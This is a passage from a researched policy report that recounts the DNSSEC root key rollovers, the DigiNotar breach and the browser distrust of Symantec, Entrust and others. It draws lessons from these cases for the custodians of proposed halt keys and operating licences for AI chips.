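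Revocation requires a signature from the key being revoked. Otherwise, a thief with one of two trusted keys could remove the other by publishing a list that left it out. The drawback is that nobody can revoke a lost key.

IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* records four root keys so far, each named after a year:

| Key | Generated | Signed the root's key list | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
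| KSK-2010 | June 2010 | July 2010 to October 2018 | Revoked on 11 January 2019 |
| KSK-2017 | October 2016 | October 2018 to October 2026 | Due for revocation on 11 January 2027 |
| KSK-2023 | April 2023 | Never | Abandoned |
| KSK-2024 | April 2024 | Since 11 October 2026 | In use |

### The postponement of 2017

ICANN planned the first root key switch for 11 October 2017, but on 27 September it announced a delay. Verisign's account on CircleID, *A Closer Look at Postponing of Root Zone KSK Rollover Decision* (2017), supported the decision and described the data behind it.

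The data came from a new feature that lets a resolver tell the root servers which root keys it trusts. In the months before the switch, some resolvers seemed not to have the new key. In *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*, a review by Verisign and ICANN staff, Wessels and Arends (2026) recall that the reports came from a fairly small group and were hard to interpret. Some resolvers reported keys that the root zone had never used. Others seemed to have the new key one moment and not the next, perhaps because several resolvers shared one address.

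ICANN could not have determined how many people would lose service even from a perfect count of resolvers, because a resolver may serve anything from a single laptop to millions of users. Huston (2018), in *Measuring the KSK Roll*, aimed to measure the number of users at risk instead, but a user's request often passes through several resolvers on its way to a root server, and only the last one is visible to that server.

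ICANN used the extra year to study the reports. Its staff and Verisign's also contacted resolver operators, as well as software developers who had forgotten to include the new key in their programs. The switch took place on 11 October 2018. ICANN reported minimal disruption and no problem close to the agreed threshold for going back to the old key. Wessels and Arends mention a few disruptions that better preparation could have avoided. These assessments come from the organisations that ran the rollover, but a large failure would have been hard to hide.

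### The key that ICANN abandoned

ICANN had planned to replace the root key every three years, so the next replacement was due in 2021. The pandemic made that impractical, and normal ceremonies resumed only in 2022. In April 2023, staff generated a new key, KSK-2023, at one site and copied it to the other in July, but they never put it into service.

The reason was that the HSMs had reached the end of their manufacturer's support, as Wessels and Arends explain, so a key generated in them would have outlived the devices' supported life. HSMs are designed not to reveal their keys, which usually makes it difficult to move a key to another manufacturer's product. ICANN switched suppliers, then introduced the new HSMs and generated KSK-2024 in the same ceremony in April 2024.

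ICANN therefore lost a year because of one manufacturer's decision about a product line. It had two sites, spare modules and volunteers on several continents, but all of the modules for that key depended on that manufacturer. Halt keys would have the same weakness if their custodians relied on a single HSM model, and the keys might need to last as long as the chips that trust them. ICANN now seems to be planning for shorter hardware lifetimes, since its schedule for April 2027 includes six new HSMs along with the next root key.

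### The switch of October 2026

IANA published KSK-2024 in the root zone on 11 January 2025, and resolvers that followed RFC 5011 could begin trusting it on 10 February. The share of resolvers reporting the new key to the root servers rose steeply at that point. By March 2025, up to 90% of the resolvers that send such reports had the new key. After about 500 days the share was above 95%, close to that at the same stage of the first rollover.

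A different measurement was much more worrying. APNIC uses online advertisements to make people's browsers look up special test names, which some resolvers answer differently depending on the keys they trust. In April 2026, fewer than 20% of users whose resolvers check signatures appeared to have KSK-2024 available. APNIC called the pattern improbable and looked for faults in the method. Many resolvers do not support the test. Those that do return an error when the key is missing, and a device that receives an error usually tries another resolver, which may give a different answer. After APNIC added another check on 20 April, the share of users who appeared to have the new key dropped from 17% to 12%, while only 7% clearly appeared to lack it.

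The switch went ahead on 11 October 2026. Four days later ICANN announced that it had completed the change as planned. It had also received reports that some systems were affected, and was assessing whether the new key was responsible. *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS, relays the announcement but gives no number of affected systems. If four-fifths of the users in APNIC's test had really lacked the new key, failures would have been widespread, so the reports to the root servers were evidently more accurate.

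The old key remains a valid trust anchor until 11 January 2027, so ICANN can go back to it for three months after the switch. It cannot go back once resolvers have processed the key's revocation, though some resolvers will miss the revocation. In July 2026, about 3.5% of reporting resolvers still listed KSK-2010, more than seven years after it was revoked. APNIC suggests that operating system updates may still contain that key.

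### Could ICANN replace a stolen key?

Both rollovers show that ICANN can replace a key that has not been compromised if it has plenty of time. KSK-2024 was in the root zone for 21 months before it took over, and in 2017 ICANN could wait a year because of some doubtful data. It could not wait that long if a thief had the key. Yet the precautions for detecting a break-in at the two sites are useful largely because, as Davies pointed out, ICANN can replace the key once it detects one.

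How fast ICANN could replace a stolen root key depends on whether resolvers already trust a second key. StJohns recommends keeping a standby key that resolvers accept in advance but that stays unused until needed. If someone stole the active key, ICANN could revoke it and sign with the standby without waiting another 30 days for resolvers to accept a new key. IANA now plans to publish each new root key about two years before switching to it, partly so that it can switch sooner in an emergency.

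The root has had no such standby for much of its history. From the revocation of KSK-2010 in January 2019 until February 2025, an up-to-date resolver that relied on automatic updates trusted only KSK-2017. This will happen again in January 2027, when KSK-2024 becomes the only valid root key. ICANN plans to generate the next key on 30 April 2027. If that key takes as long to reach resolvers as KSK-2024 did, the root will have no standby for 13 months, until about February 2028.

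If the root key were stolen during the gap, ICANN could revoke it, but under RFC 5011 a resolver whose last root key has been revoked treats the root as unsigned. Names would keep working, but without protection against forgery. If ICANN lost the key instead, it could neither revoke it nor use it to introduce a new one, and checks would fail once the existing signatures expired. In both cases, operators and software makers would have to install a new key by hand or through a software update. Even with 21 months to prepare, some systems may have been unready in October 2026, and an emergency might allow only weeks. Hardaker and Kumari (2017), in *Security Considerations for RFC5011 Publishers*, calculated that even the automatic method needs "much longer than intuition would suggest" to replace or revoke a key safely.

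A standby key also helps only if it survives whatever happened to the active key. Davies raised this problem in 2020 and suggested storing a standby in a different facility with different safeguards. That would be expensive, and ICANN would need to work out how to hold ceremonies there. The expense is easier to justify for a halt key, because after a theft, chip owners in many countries might have to wait for a replacement key before they could safely restart their machines.

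## How did browsers end trust in DigiNotar?

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority (CA) that signed certificates for websites and for much of the Dutch government's online business. In the summer of 2011 an intruder took control of its servers and issued at least 531 false certificates. Somebody then used one of them to intercept the Google traffic of people in Iran. DigiNotar discovered the break-in after a month, but told neither the browser makers nor the Dutch government. Once outsiders noticed in late August, browser makers shipped updates that rejected every DigiNotar certificate, genuine or false. The Dutch government believed at first that its own certificates were safe and asked Mozilla to exempt them, which Mozilla agreed to do. It later asked Microsoft to delay an update to give it time to replace them, and Microsoft also agreed. DigiNotar was bankrupt about three weeks after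 the news broke.

Most of the evidence comes from Fox-IT, a Dutch security company that DigiNotar hired on 30 August and that continued its work for the interior ministry. Its chief executive, Prins (2011), in *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach “Operation Black Tulip”*, gave preliminary findings within a week. Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues (2012), in *Black Tulip*, followed with a full account a year later, from which these dates come:

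| Date in 2011 | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 June | The intruder breaks into two of DigiNotar's public web servers |
| 1 July | The intruder reaches the protected network that contains the certificate servers |
| 10 July, 13:05 | The intruder issues the first false certificate, for Google's sites |
| 19 July | DigiNotar discovers false certificates and starts to revoke them |
| 20 July | The intruder issues the last known false certificates |
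| 4 August | Large-scale interception begins in Iran |
| 28 August | A Gmail user posts a browser warning on a Google forum |
| 29 August | DigiNotar revokes the Google certificate |
| 3 September | The Dutch government publicly withdraws its trust in DigiNotar |
| 20 September | A court declares DigiNotar bankrupt |

### How the intruder reached the signing keys

The web servers ran outdated software with known security holes. The intruder moved from them into the office network and then to the certificate servers, using tunnels that sent remote-control sessions through a port meant for ordinary web traffic. Employees had to pass several electronic doors and a hand scanner and type a PIN to enter the room with the certificate servers. But administrators could also reach the servers over the network, and all eight belonged to the same Windows domain, so one administrator's password gave access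 to all of them. According to Prins, the password was weak enough to crack by trying combinations.

DigiNotar kept its private keys in a hardware security module (HSM), but the intruder could use them without copying them. Once an employee activated a key with a smart card and a PIN, the HSM signed whatever the certificate server sent it. DigiNotar required two people to approve each customer's request, but they recorded their approval in office software, where the HSM could not check it. Many keys were active around the clock because the servers used them to sign routine lists of revoked certificates.

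DigiNotar said it had kept the smart card for its card-payment certificates in a vault throughout the break-in. The intruder also controlled the server for those certificates, but could not have signed anything with its key without the card. Hoogstraaten and colleagues concluded that only the payment certificates were still trustworthy. ICANN protects the root key in much the same way, keeping its HSMs offline and the cards in locked boxes between ceremonies. Halt keys would need the same protection, but it would be harder to maintain for a key that signs new operating licences every day, because staff would be tempted to leave the card in the machine.

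### Six weeks of silence

DigiNotar's automatic daily test, which compared its certificates with its office records, had stopped working. When staff restored it on 19 July, it found certificates that no customer had ordered. DigiNotar revoked 128 certificates that day, 129 more on 21 July and another 75 on 27 July. Also on 27 July, a security firm that regularly tested DigiNotar's defences reported that the intruder had taken over two of the certificate servers. Fox-IT later found that the intruder had taken over all eight. On 28 July, staff saw that somebody in Iran had been checking whether one of the false certificates was valid.

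By the end of July, DigiNotar believed it had the problem under control. It may have sincerely thought there was nothing left to announce, but announcing a break-in would also have threatened its whole business, because a CA sells trust. A custodian of halt keys could keep quiet for either reason. Two ministers wrote in a letter of 5 September that DigiNotar had never informed the government. The letter is printed in *Informatie- en communicatietechnologie (ICT)* (2011), the papers on information technology of the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch lower house. In October, members of the house passed a motion calling for a legal duty to report such breaches.

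DigiNotar had missed at least one false certificate, valid for every Google site. The attackers in Iran probably sent people to an imitation of Google by planting forged DNS answers, which DNSSEC is designed to guard against. Because the imitation had a certificate from a trusted CA, most browsers gave no warning. The attackers could probably read their victims' email, and could copy the login cookies that would let them back into the accounts later.

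Many browsers checked with DigiNotar's server whether the Google certificate was still valid. Under the standard of the time, the server returned "good" for any serial number that DigiNotar had not revoked, including numbers it had no record of issuing. It returned "good" for the Google certificate 654,313 times, to 298,140 internet addresses. About 95% of the requests came from Iran, and most of the others seem to have come from privacy services that relay their users' traffic. The number of victims is uncertain, because several people can share an address and some older browsers did not check. For most of August, requests about a certificate missing from DigiNotar's records accumulated in its logs, but apparently nobody checked the logs.

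Google's Chrome browser exposed the attack because it had an extra check for Google's own sites. After a user in Iran posted Chrome's warning on a forum, the German government's computer emergency team alerted its Dutch counterpart, Govcert, which called DigiNotar on 29 August. DigiNotar's staff could not find the certificate in their system, so to revoke it they had to create another certificate with the same serial number and revoke that one.

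The attackers might have gone unnoticed for much longer if they had chosen a site whose owner did not also make a browser. CAs now publish certificates in open logs, through a system called Certificate Transparency, so site owners can look for false ones. The risk that a stolen halt key goes unnoticed depends on what the thief signs with it. Chip owners would notice a false stop order at once, because their chips would stop. A false operating licence would keep chips running when they should have stopped, and the chips' owner might be the person who wanted it and so have no reason to report it.

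### Why DigiNotar could not just cancel the false certificates

A CA needs a certificate's serial number to revoke it. Of the 531 false certificates that Hoogstraaten and colleagues identified, 198 appeared only in activity logs, which did not include serial numbers. The investigators recognised the 531 by their unlikely names, such as www.cia.gov and "VeriSign Root CA". If the intruder had also made a certificate for an ordinary Dutch company, it would have looked like a legitimate one.

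The logs were also unreliable. Each server kept its logs on its own disks, where the intruder could change them, and the intruder had deleted records from the databases. Investigators could therefore use suspicious entries as clues, but could not conclude from a lack of them that nothing had happened. They found 236 serial numbers that matched no known certificate, two of them on the server that issued certificates for the government. These might have come from software errors or from false certificates. The HSM's logs could not show which, because the HSM erased them whenever someone switched it off, and DigiNotar had not stored copies elsewhere.

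Even certificates from before the break-in were suspect, because the software may have allowed the intruder to make a certificate with the same serial number and dates as a genuine one but a different public key. On 1 September, on Fox-IT's advice, DigiNotar's server began returning "revoked" for every serial number missing from the office records. This did not stop certificates that duplicated a known serial number, and it protected only people whose browsers checked certificates with the server.

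If an intruder gained use of a halt key, its custodian would need a list of everything the key had signed. The HSM or a separate machine would have to keep that list where the people and computers that request signatures could not alter it. Without such a list, the custodian would be in DigiNotar's position, and the only safe course would be to replace the key.

### How browsers rejected the whole authority

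In Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up*, Johnathan Nightingale, the director of Firefox engineering, gave three reasons for removing DigiNotar permanently. DigiNotar had not warned Mozilla about the false certificates, although some were for Mozilla's own add-ons site. Nobody could tell how many others had been issued, and attackers were already using the certificates.

Mozilla had been more lenient with Comodo, another CA, after a break-in in March 2011. A phrase that the intruder left in a script at DigiNotar had also turned up at Comodo, so the same person may have been responsible for both. Comodo reported its false certificates immediately, and Mozilla blocked them but continued to trust the company. Some readers of Nightingale's post thought that Comodo deserved removal too. Another replied that punishing a CA for a mistake it had handled well would teach other CAs to hide theirs.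 That seems right, and it applies to halt keys too, because a custodian who expects to lose the job after any reported breach has a strong reason not to report one.

The update left DigiNotar's root certificate in Firefox but marked it as untrusted. Deleting it would have made DigiNotar an unknown CA, which users can choose to trust. Users could not click past the block for certificates dated after 1 July, but they still could for older ones, on the assumption that the intruder had not backdated any. Daniel Veditz of Mozilla thought the evidence supported this assumption, but admitted that the first investigation had missed a batch of certificates and the second might have too. Fox-IT's final report did not rule out backdating.

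Microsoft needed several attempts to end trust in DigiNotar. On 29 August, it removed two DigiNotar roots from its list of trusted CAs, which protected users of Windows Vista and later versions (Forstrom, 2011, *More on Microsoft's response to the DigiNotar compromise*). A second update, in early September, put DigiNotar's certificates on a list of untrusted ones. A third followed on 13 September because two other CAs, Entrust and GTE CyberTrust, had signed certificates for DigiNotar that gave Windows another way to accept it. *More on DigiNotar Certificates, and September Bulletins* (Voss, 2011) lists six of these certificates. The third update's versions for Windows XP and Windows Server 2003 left out the certificates from the second update, and Microsoft had to correct them on 19 September (Route Fifty, 2011).

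One reader of Nightingale's post objected that Mozilla was acting as judge, jury and executioner, and harming thousands of innocent DigiNotar customers. Veditz answered that no CA has a right to a place in Firefox, that leaving DigiNotar in would put many more people at risk, and that anyone who disagreed could use another browser. The last point is a good defence for a browser maker but would not work for a chip maker, because the owner of a data centre cannot replace thousands of chips when it disagrees with the manufacturer about whether to trust a halt authority.

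### The exemption that Mozilla granted and withdrew

DigiNotar issued two main kinds of certificate. Its own-brand certificates depended on DigiNotar's root, while those for PKIoverheid, a government programme, depended on a root that belonged to the Dutch state. Dutch agencies used the PKIoverheid certificates for services such as citizen logins and the vehicle and property registers.

The Dutch justice inspectorate's review of the crisis, *Evaluatie van de rijkscrisisorganisatie tijdens de DigiNotar-crisis*, describes a call on 30 August in which DigiNotar told Govcert that the break-in had affected only its own brand. Govcert assured Mozilla that DigiNotar issued the government certificates separately and that they were safe. At the government's request, Mozilla exempted them in its first update.

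On 2 September, Fox-IT told officials that it could not rule out false government certificates. The government withdrew its assurance, and Mozilla prepared a second update without the exemption. The exemption probably did little harm, since investigators never proved that the intruder had issued a false government certificate. But Govcert had vouched for DigiNotar before anyone independent had examined the servers, and it seems to have relied heavily on DigiNotar's own account, even though the company had just hidden a break-in for six weeks.

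That evening, Dutch ministers called the board of DigiNotar's American owner, Vasco Data Security International, and agreed that the state would take over DigiNotar's operations. During the night, the interior minister told reporters that he could not guarantee the reliability of government websites. Officials wanted control so they could move DigiNotar's customers to other suppliers in an orderly way. They also hoped to stop browser makers from rejecting the Dutch state's root, which would have disabled government certificates from suppliers that had done nothing wrong.

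### The week that Microsoft gave the Netherlands

Microsoft planned to release its second update on Tuesday 6 September. The Dutch government worried more about computers that exchanged data automatically, which would fail to connect, than about people, who could often click past a warning. Tens of thousands of DigiNotar certificates were in use, and officials did not know what all of them were for. At a meeting on 4 September, they feared that even payments might stop.

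According to the Inspectie Veiligheid en Justitie, the government would lose the public's trust if it called the certificates safe and Microsoft then blocked them, but it might cause the disruption itself if it called them unsafe. Forstrom confirmed that Microsoft would delay the update by a week in the Netherlands "at the explicit request of the Dutch government". Dutch users who wanted it earlier could install it manually. The rest of the world received it automatically on 6 September and the Netherlands on 13 September, according to the ministers' next letter to the Tweede Kamer.

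The delay was risky but reasonable. The known attack was in Iran, and the government had seen no sign of false certificates being used against Dutch citizens. Microsoft also limited the delay to one country and set its end in advance. The update caused limited disruption, mostly to the online services of a few municipalities, and the critical systems that had changed certificates kept working. Some organisations still weren't ready, so they blocked the update on their own machines.

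The removal was disruptive even with the extra week. Lawyers went back to exchanging documents with the courts on paper. New on-board computers for taxis were to use DigiNotar certificates, and the ministers expected them to reach the market about six months late. The tax authority promised leniency to businesses that missed deadlines because of the crisis. Banks, Schiphol airport and the national railway were not affected. Dependence on DigiNotar also hampered the investigation, because Fox-IT could not examine two systems that the tax and customs administration needed to keep running.

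If somebody compromised the key that signed its data centres' operating licences, a government would have similar reasons to ask for a delay. The request might be justified, but each day of delay would also help whoever had the key. Custodians could reduce the pressure by distributing a spare key in advance. They could also agree in advance who may grant a delay and for how long, which Microsoft and the Dutch government had to settle over a weekend in 2011.

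### Bankruptcy

On 14 September the Dutch telecommunications regulator, OPTA, ended DigiNotar's registration as a supplier of legally binding electronic signatures. DigiNotar filed for bankruptcy on 19 September, and a Haarlem court declared it bankrupt the next day. Vasco had bought the company only at the start of that year. The Dutch trade magazine Computable reported in 2012 that Vasco had commissioned its own investigation, partly to decide whether to seek compensation from DigiNotar's former main shareholders.

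Work continued after the bankruptcy because customers were still using DigiNotar's certificates. The last of the government certificates and legally binding signatures stayed valid until 28 September, and the land registry, notaries and bailiffs needed special measures to keep exchanging data after that. Most of DigiNotar's remaining public certificates lasted until 1 November. The tax administration kept using some of its certificates after that date, having added security measures and accepted the remaining risk.

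## Why did removing Symantec take more than a year, and what have later removals added?

Symantec, an American security company, was too big a certificate authority (CA) to remove in a week. Its brands, including VeriSign, Thawte, GeoTrust and RapidSSL, accounted for more than 30% of all valid certificates in January 2015. In 2017 browser makers concluded that Symantec had let partner companies issue certificates without proper supervision. They had blocked DigiNotar within days when attackers were already using a false certificate, but nobody knew of an attack that used Symantec's certificates, and blocking them all at once would have broken a large part of the web. Google's Chrome therefore rejected them in stages that ended in October 2018, 21 months after the inquiry into Symantec began, and Firefox finished two months later. Browser makers have since removed several smaller CAs more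 quickly, mostly by letting existing certificates expire.

### How the public logs exposed Symantec

Google engineers designed Certificate Transparency, the system of public certificate logs, after the DigiNotar break-in. Before a CA issues a certificate, it sends a draft to several logs run by different organisations. Each log returns a signed timestamp, a promise to publish the certificate, usually within a day. The CA attaches the timestamps to the certificate, and browsers that enforce the system reject certificates without them. Each log also signs a single hash of all its entries. Anyone who has kept an earlier hash can check that the log has only added entries since then.

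The logs cannot stop a CA from issuing a false certificate, but they make it hard to use one without leaving a public trace. In September 2015, Google found a certificate for google.com that it had never requested. Symantec said its staff had made it for testing, and reported 23 such certificates. Sleevi (2015) wrote in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* that Google then found more with only the logs "and a few minutes of work". Symantec looked again and found another 164, as well as 2,458 for unregistered domains.

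Google responded by requiring Symantec to log every certificate it issued from 1 June 2016. At the time, Chrome required other CAs to log only Extended Validation certificates, for which the CA also checks which company runs the website.

The second inquiry began with a list of about 270 suspicious certificates from several CAs, which Andrew Ayer, an independent researcher, published on 19 January 2017. Ayer had found them by searching the logs for words such as "test" and "example". Symantec had issued 127 of the certificates.

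### How 127 certificates became 30,000

CrossCert, a South Korean company, had issued all 127 certificates. It was one of four partners that could check applicants and issue certificates in Symantec's name. Symantec said that its software had flagged the certificates as breaking the rules, but that CrossCert's managers had told staff to override the warnings. Symantec suspended CrossCert's access on the day Ayer's list appeared, and the next day it revoked the 31 certificates that were still valid.

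Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues*, a public case file, records that Symantec had no process for reviewing these overrides. Symantec relied on outside audits to supervise its partners, and the audits were poor. CrossCert had narrowed the scope of its audit to save money, which the auditor's report did not mention. Another partner, Certisur, had apparently never had the audit that Mozilla required for website certificates. A third, Certsuperior, had an insecure network and let untrained staff issue certificates. Symantec made Certsuperior fix these problems, but until the inquiry it did not check the certificates that Certsuperior had already issued.

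Symantec ended the partner programme for website certificates. It agreed to recheck more than 10,000 certificates from CrossCert and review more than 20,000 from the other three partners. In March, Google wrote that the initial 127 had "expanded to include at least 30,000 certificates". Symantec called this "exaggerated and misleading" in a reply reprinted in *Symantec deserves a certificate for shouting about Google*. It said that it had found only 127 faulty certificates, that they had harmed no consumers, and that Google had singled it out although several CAs were involved.

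Symantec was right about the number. The 30,000 certificates needed checking, but there is no evidence that most of them were faulty. However, Symantec could not show that they were sound, because CrossCert had kept incomplete records of its checks, and for the other partners Symantec relied on records the partners had made themselves. Google's case also depended less on the number than on Symantec's supervision of these partners. Symantec had let other companies issue certificates for any website, and for years it had not noticed that some of them were misusing this power or had inadequate audits.

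Mozilla's file is fairer to Symantec than Google's announcement was. It lists 17 issues, includes Symantec's answers, and strikes out two charges that the evidence did not support. Some of the others were minor, such as a software flaw that Symantec fixed within a week. One of the more serious was that Symantec had signed certificates for a bridge to the US government's certificate system. As a result, browsers apparently trusted that whole system, including unaudited authorities, for much of the period from 2009 to 2016.

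The file also records that Mozilla had received Symantec audits listing failures and had not objected. A custodian of halt keys would presumably have annual audits too, but they would be of little use unless someone outside the organization had a duty to read them and the power to act.

### Google's first proposal and the final plan

Google published its first proposal on 23 March 2017 and its final plan on 27 July. Markham (2017), in *Final Decision by Google on Symantec*, passed the plan on to Mozilla's mailing list. The two differ considerably:

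| | March proposal | July plan |
|---|---|---|
| Existing certificates | Chrome would accept shorter and shorter lifetimes, from 33 months in Chrome 59 down to nine months in Chrome 64 | Chrome would reject the older ones in April 2018 and the rest in October 2018 |
| New certificates | Symantec could keep issuing them, for nine months at most | Another CA would have to issue them from December 2017 |
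| Symantec's systems | Chrome would continue to trust them, with restrictions | Chrome would stop trusting them permanently |

The March proposal would also have removed the special display for Extended Validation certificates for at least a year.

Website owners found the March schedule confusing. One developer pointed out that it was gradual only for Google, because an individual site would work until a particular Chrome release and then break. The developer suggested warnings that became more severe over time. Google had considered this, but a browser that only shows a warning still sends login cookies and other private data over the suspect connection.

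Another owner accused Google of bullying 30,000 innocent customers, and asked why it did not simply make Symantec repeat the checks. Symantec proposed something similar in April, offering more frequent audits and an outside review of its work on the partners' certificates. Symantec (2017) also said large customers did not know everything that depended on its certificates. Some had devices and mobile apps that accepted only Symantec's, so replacing a certificate would mean rewriting software. According to Symantec, these customers had taken little part in the public debate because large companies rarely let employees discuss security on open forums.

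By the summer, Google and Mozilla wanted a different remedy. Independent companies would check applicants and issue certificates for Symantec while it built new systems. Google first wanted this arrangement in place by 8 August 2017. Medin (2017), in *Symantec Update on SubCA Proposal*, explained why Symantec thought this impossible:

- Connecting Symantec's customer systems to another CA's would take about 16 weeks.
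- Buying hardware security modules (HSMs), holding key ceremonies and installing the equipment at two sites could take up to 12 weeks, in parallel with the other work.
- The new operator would need hundreds of people to check applicants, in several languages and at all hours.
- Customers would have to replace more than 230,000 certificates early, and many of them froze changes to their systems over the end-of-year holidays.

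Symantec asked for a first deadline of 1 May 2018 and urged browser makers to consider February 2019. At least one participant suspected that Symantec wanted to wait until the old certificates had expired. Google settled on December 2017 for the new operator and April 2018 for the first large removal, which was close to what Symantec had requested.

The final plan was harsher on Symantec itself than the original, although Böck (2017), in *Symantec sells certificate business to DigiCert*, described it as "significantly milder", which is true of the timetable. The March proposal would have let Symantec keep running its own CA with shorter-lived certificates, whereas the July plan required it to hand the work to a competitor and build new systems before it could take the work back.

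### The three stages

Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* describes how Chrome carried out the removal:

| Release | Symantec certificates rejected | Reason for the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome 65, March 2018 | Those that the old systems issued after 1 December 2017 | The new operator was ready on that date |
| Chrome 66, April 2018 | Those issued before 1 June 2016 | Symantec had not had to log them all, so outsiders could not check them |
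| Chrome 70, October 2018 | All others from the old systems | Customers had had more than ten months to get replacements from the new operator |

The June 2016 cut-off shows the value of the logs. Google trusted Symantec certificates issued from then on, which outsiders could inspect, for six months longer than earlier ones.

Google chose the release dates to suit website owners. It considered October 2017 for the first large removal but thought this gave too little notice. The December and January releases were too close to the holidays, and so was the preparation for the March release, so Google chose April.

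Mozilla had proposed rejecting the older certificates in December 2017. According to Markham, acting before Google would have meant "leading on compatibility risk". If one browser rejects a site that the others accept, users tend to blame the browser and may switch to another. Google had the same worry in March, when it did not know what its competitors would do. It noted that Apple and Microsoft did not discuss such changes publicly before making them.

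The final stage was still difficult after all this notice. In July 2018, 3.5% of the top million websites were using certificates that browsers were about to reject, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Mozilla Delay Distrust with Continued Symantec Certificate Use*. By October the figure was still well over 1%, although replacements were free. Mozilla postponed its block from Firefox 63 to Firefox 64, which came out that December (*Delaying Further Symantec TLS Certificate Distrust*, 2018). Google began its block in October with a small percentage of Chrome 70 users and extended it to the rest over several weeks.

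A phased removal is safe only if the keys are still secure. Symantec's failures were in supervision, and nobody had shown that anyone had stolen its private keys. Chip makers could give owners a similar period to switch custodians if the custodian of an AI halt key became careless but the key was still secure. If someone had stolen the key, the same delay would give the thief more than a year to use it.

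### The sale and the exemptions

Symantec chose DigiCert, an American CA, as the new operator, then decided to sell DigiCert its whole certificate business instead of building new systems. The sale closed on 31 October 2017. DigiCert and Symantec's *DigiCert Completes Acquisition of Symantec's Website Security and Related PKI Solutions* (2017) gives the price as $950 million in cash and about 30% of DigiCert's shares.

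The sale was good for customers, because DigiCert replaced their certificates for free and they could keep their contracts. It also made the removal a weaker punishment than it might seem, though Symantec did lose control of the business. For halt keys, continuity would matter more than punishment. Chip owners would need another organisation ready to take over custody. Symantec's case took four months to go from a final plan to a working replacement, even with several established CAs bidding for the job.

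Eight subordinate authorities, which are CAs that operate under another CA's root, were exempt. Symantec had signed them, but Google owned one and Apple owned seven. *Mozilla's Plan for Symantec Roots* (Markham, 2017) explains that the two companies ran these authorities themselves, nobody had questioned how they did it, and many of their devices might fail if the certificates above them changed. Mozilla thought a year was far too short for them to move.

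These are good reasons, but the exemption benefited two of the companies that decide which CAs browsers trust. Peter Bowen, a participant in the discussion, pointed out that other companies also had software that accepted only Symantec's roots. Those companies had to rely on whatever arrangement DigiCert could make. The exemption would have looked fairer if browser makers had published a general test and let any company apply. Mozilla did ask whether any other authorities were in the same position, and Markham published the list.

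Exemptions also complicated the removal. Mozilla had to leave three Symantec roots in its list and write special code to reject almost every certificate issued under them. Another participant, David Illsley, warned that other software uses Mozilla's list without that code and might continue to trust the roots completely.

### Removals since Symantec

Entrust, another large American CA, lost the trust of Google, Apple and Mozilla in 2024. It had repeatedly failed to revoke faulty certificates on time and to keep its promises to improve. Nobody had broken into its systems. For this removal, Chrome used a new method that rejects certificates first recorded in public logs after a chosen date and accepts older ones until they expire. A CA can't get around this method by backdating certificates, which had been a worry with DigiNotar, because the timestamps come from the logs and not from the CA.

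The method spares website owners most of the disruption that Symantec's customers went through, because they only need to choose a different CA at the next renewal. It has become more effective as certificate lifetimes have shortened. In 2017 some Symantec certificates were valid for more than three years, but since March 2026 the limit for all new certificates has been 200 days. Operating licences for AI chips could work the same way. If each licence lasted a week, chips could stop accepting new licences from a discredited custodian, and the existing ones would expire within days.

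Google used it again in 2025 for Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary. It announced the decision on 30 May, and Chrome rejected certificates issued after 31 July. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) states that a CA's value to Chrome's users must exceed the risk of continuing to trust it. The Stack (2025) quotes Google's complaint of "a pattern of compliance failures, unmet improvement commitments" and a lack of measurable progress. Chrome can therefore remove a CA for an accumulation of small failures that harmed nobody. That standard is sensible because one serious mistake by a CA could affect every website, but it gives Google a lot of discretion.

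The Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* says that if a user or company explicitly trusts a removed root on their own computers, its certificates will continue to work there. This opt-out is a valuable safeguard against a bad decision by Google, but a halt mechanism could not offer it to chip owners.

The most serious case of 2026 involved eMudhra, an Indian CA. On 17 October, a researcher called Wayne reported that eMudhra had generated eight of its signing keys with almost no randomness, so anyone could work out the private keys from the public certificates. Wayne proved it by signing a message with each key. *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026), a public notice about the incident, reports that the keys had been exposed since April 2025. Chrome and Firefox blocked them on the day of Wayne's report, Apple two days later and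 Microsoft the day after that.

Chrome removed one of eMudhra's two roots soon after blocking the keys, and kept the other under review while it asked how eMudhra generated and stored its keys. The answers did not convince Google that the problem was limited to the eight keys, according to the Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2026). Chrome will therefore phase out the second root by the log-based method. eMudhra had already announced that it was leaving the worldwide market for website certificates.

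HSMs, safes and quorums would not have protected these keys, because an attacker did not need physical access to them. Anyone setting up a halt key would need independent experts to check how the devices produce random numbers before any chip relied on the key. The logs contained no certificates from the eight keys for the period of exposure, so attackers could not have fooled browsers that require logging. Much other software does not require logging, so the logs cannot rule out an attack on that software.

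Chrome's next deadline is in March 2027, when it will start showing warnings for sites that depend on certain CA keys of a common type, ECDSA P-256. Pogorelec (2026) reported the change on 4 December, about three months ahead, in *Chrome's March 2027 certificate change puts some website operators on a deadline*.

### A court order against a mass revocation

CAs, like browser makers, may have to cancel many certificates quickly. On 29 July 2024, DigiCert told 6,807 customers that it would revoke 83,267 of their certificates within about 24 hours. An applicant can prove control of a website by adding a DNS record with a random name that the CA supplies. The name should start with an underscore so that it cannot match the name of a real site, but some of DigiCert's systems had left the underscore out for almost five years. The chance that anyone had exploited this was tiny, but the industry's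 rules require a CA to revoke certificates within 24 hours if it did not check control of the website properly.

Alegeus Technologies, an American company that administers health benefit accounts, could not replace its certificates in time. It sued in a federal court in Utah, which issued a temporary restraining order on 30 July barring DigiCert from revoking them. DigiCert gave other customers who faced exceptional difficulties, including operators of critical infrastructure, until 3 August to replace theirs.

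The delay probably did no harm, since the risk was so small. But a single customer got a court to block a security measure within a day, even though the rules DigiCert had agreed to allowed no delay. The owner of a large AI data centre would lose far more from a halt than Alegeus would have lost from a revocation, and could afford better lawyers. A halt authority that had to act within hours would need to know beforehand which courts could stop its custodian and how quickly the authority could get a hearing.

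The case also showed how badly prepared many customers were. Since March 2025, Mozilla has required CAs to have a mass revocation plan and to test it every year. The CA/Browser Forum, in which CAs and browser makers agree on common rules, has had a similar requirement since December 2025. The plan must cover matters such as when to activate it, who does what, and how to reach customers.

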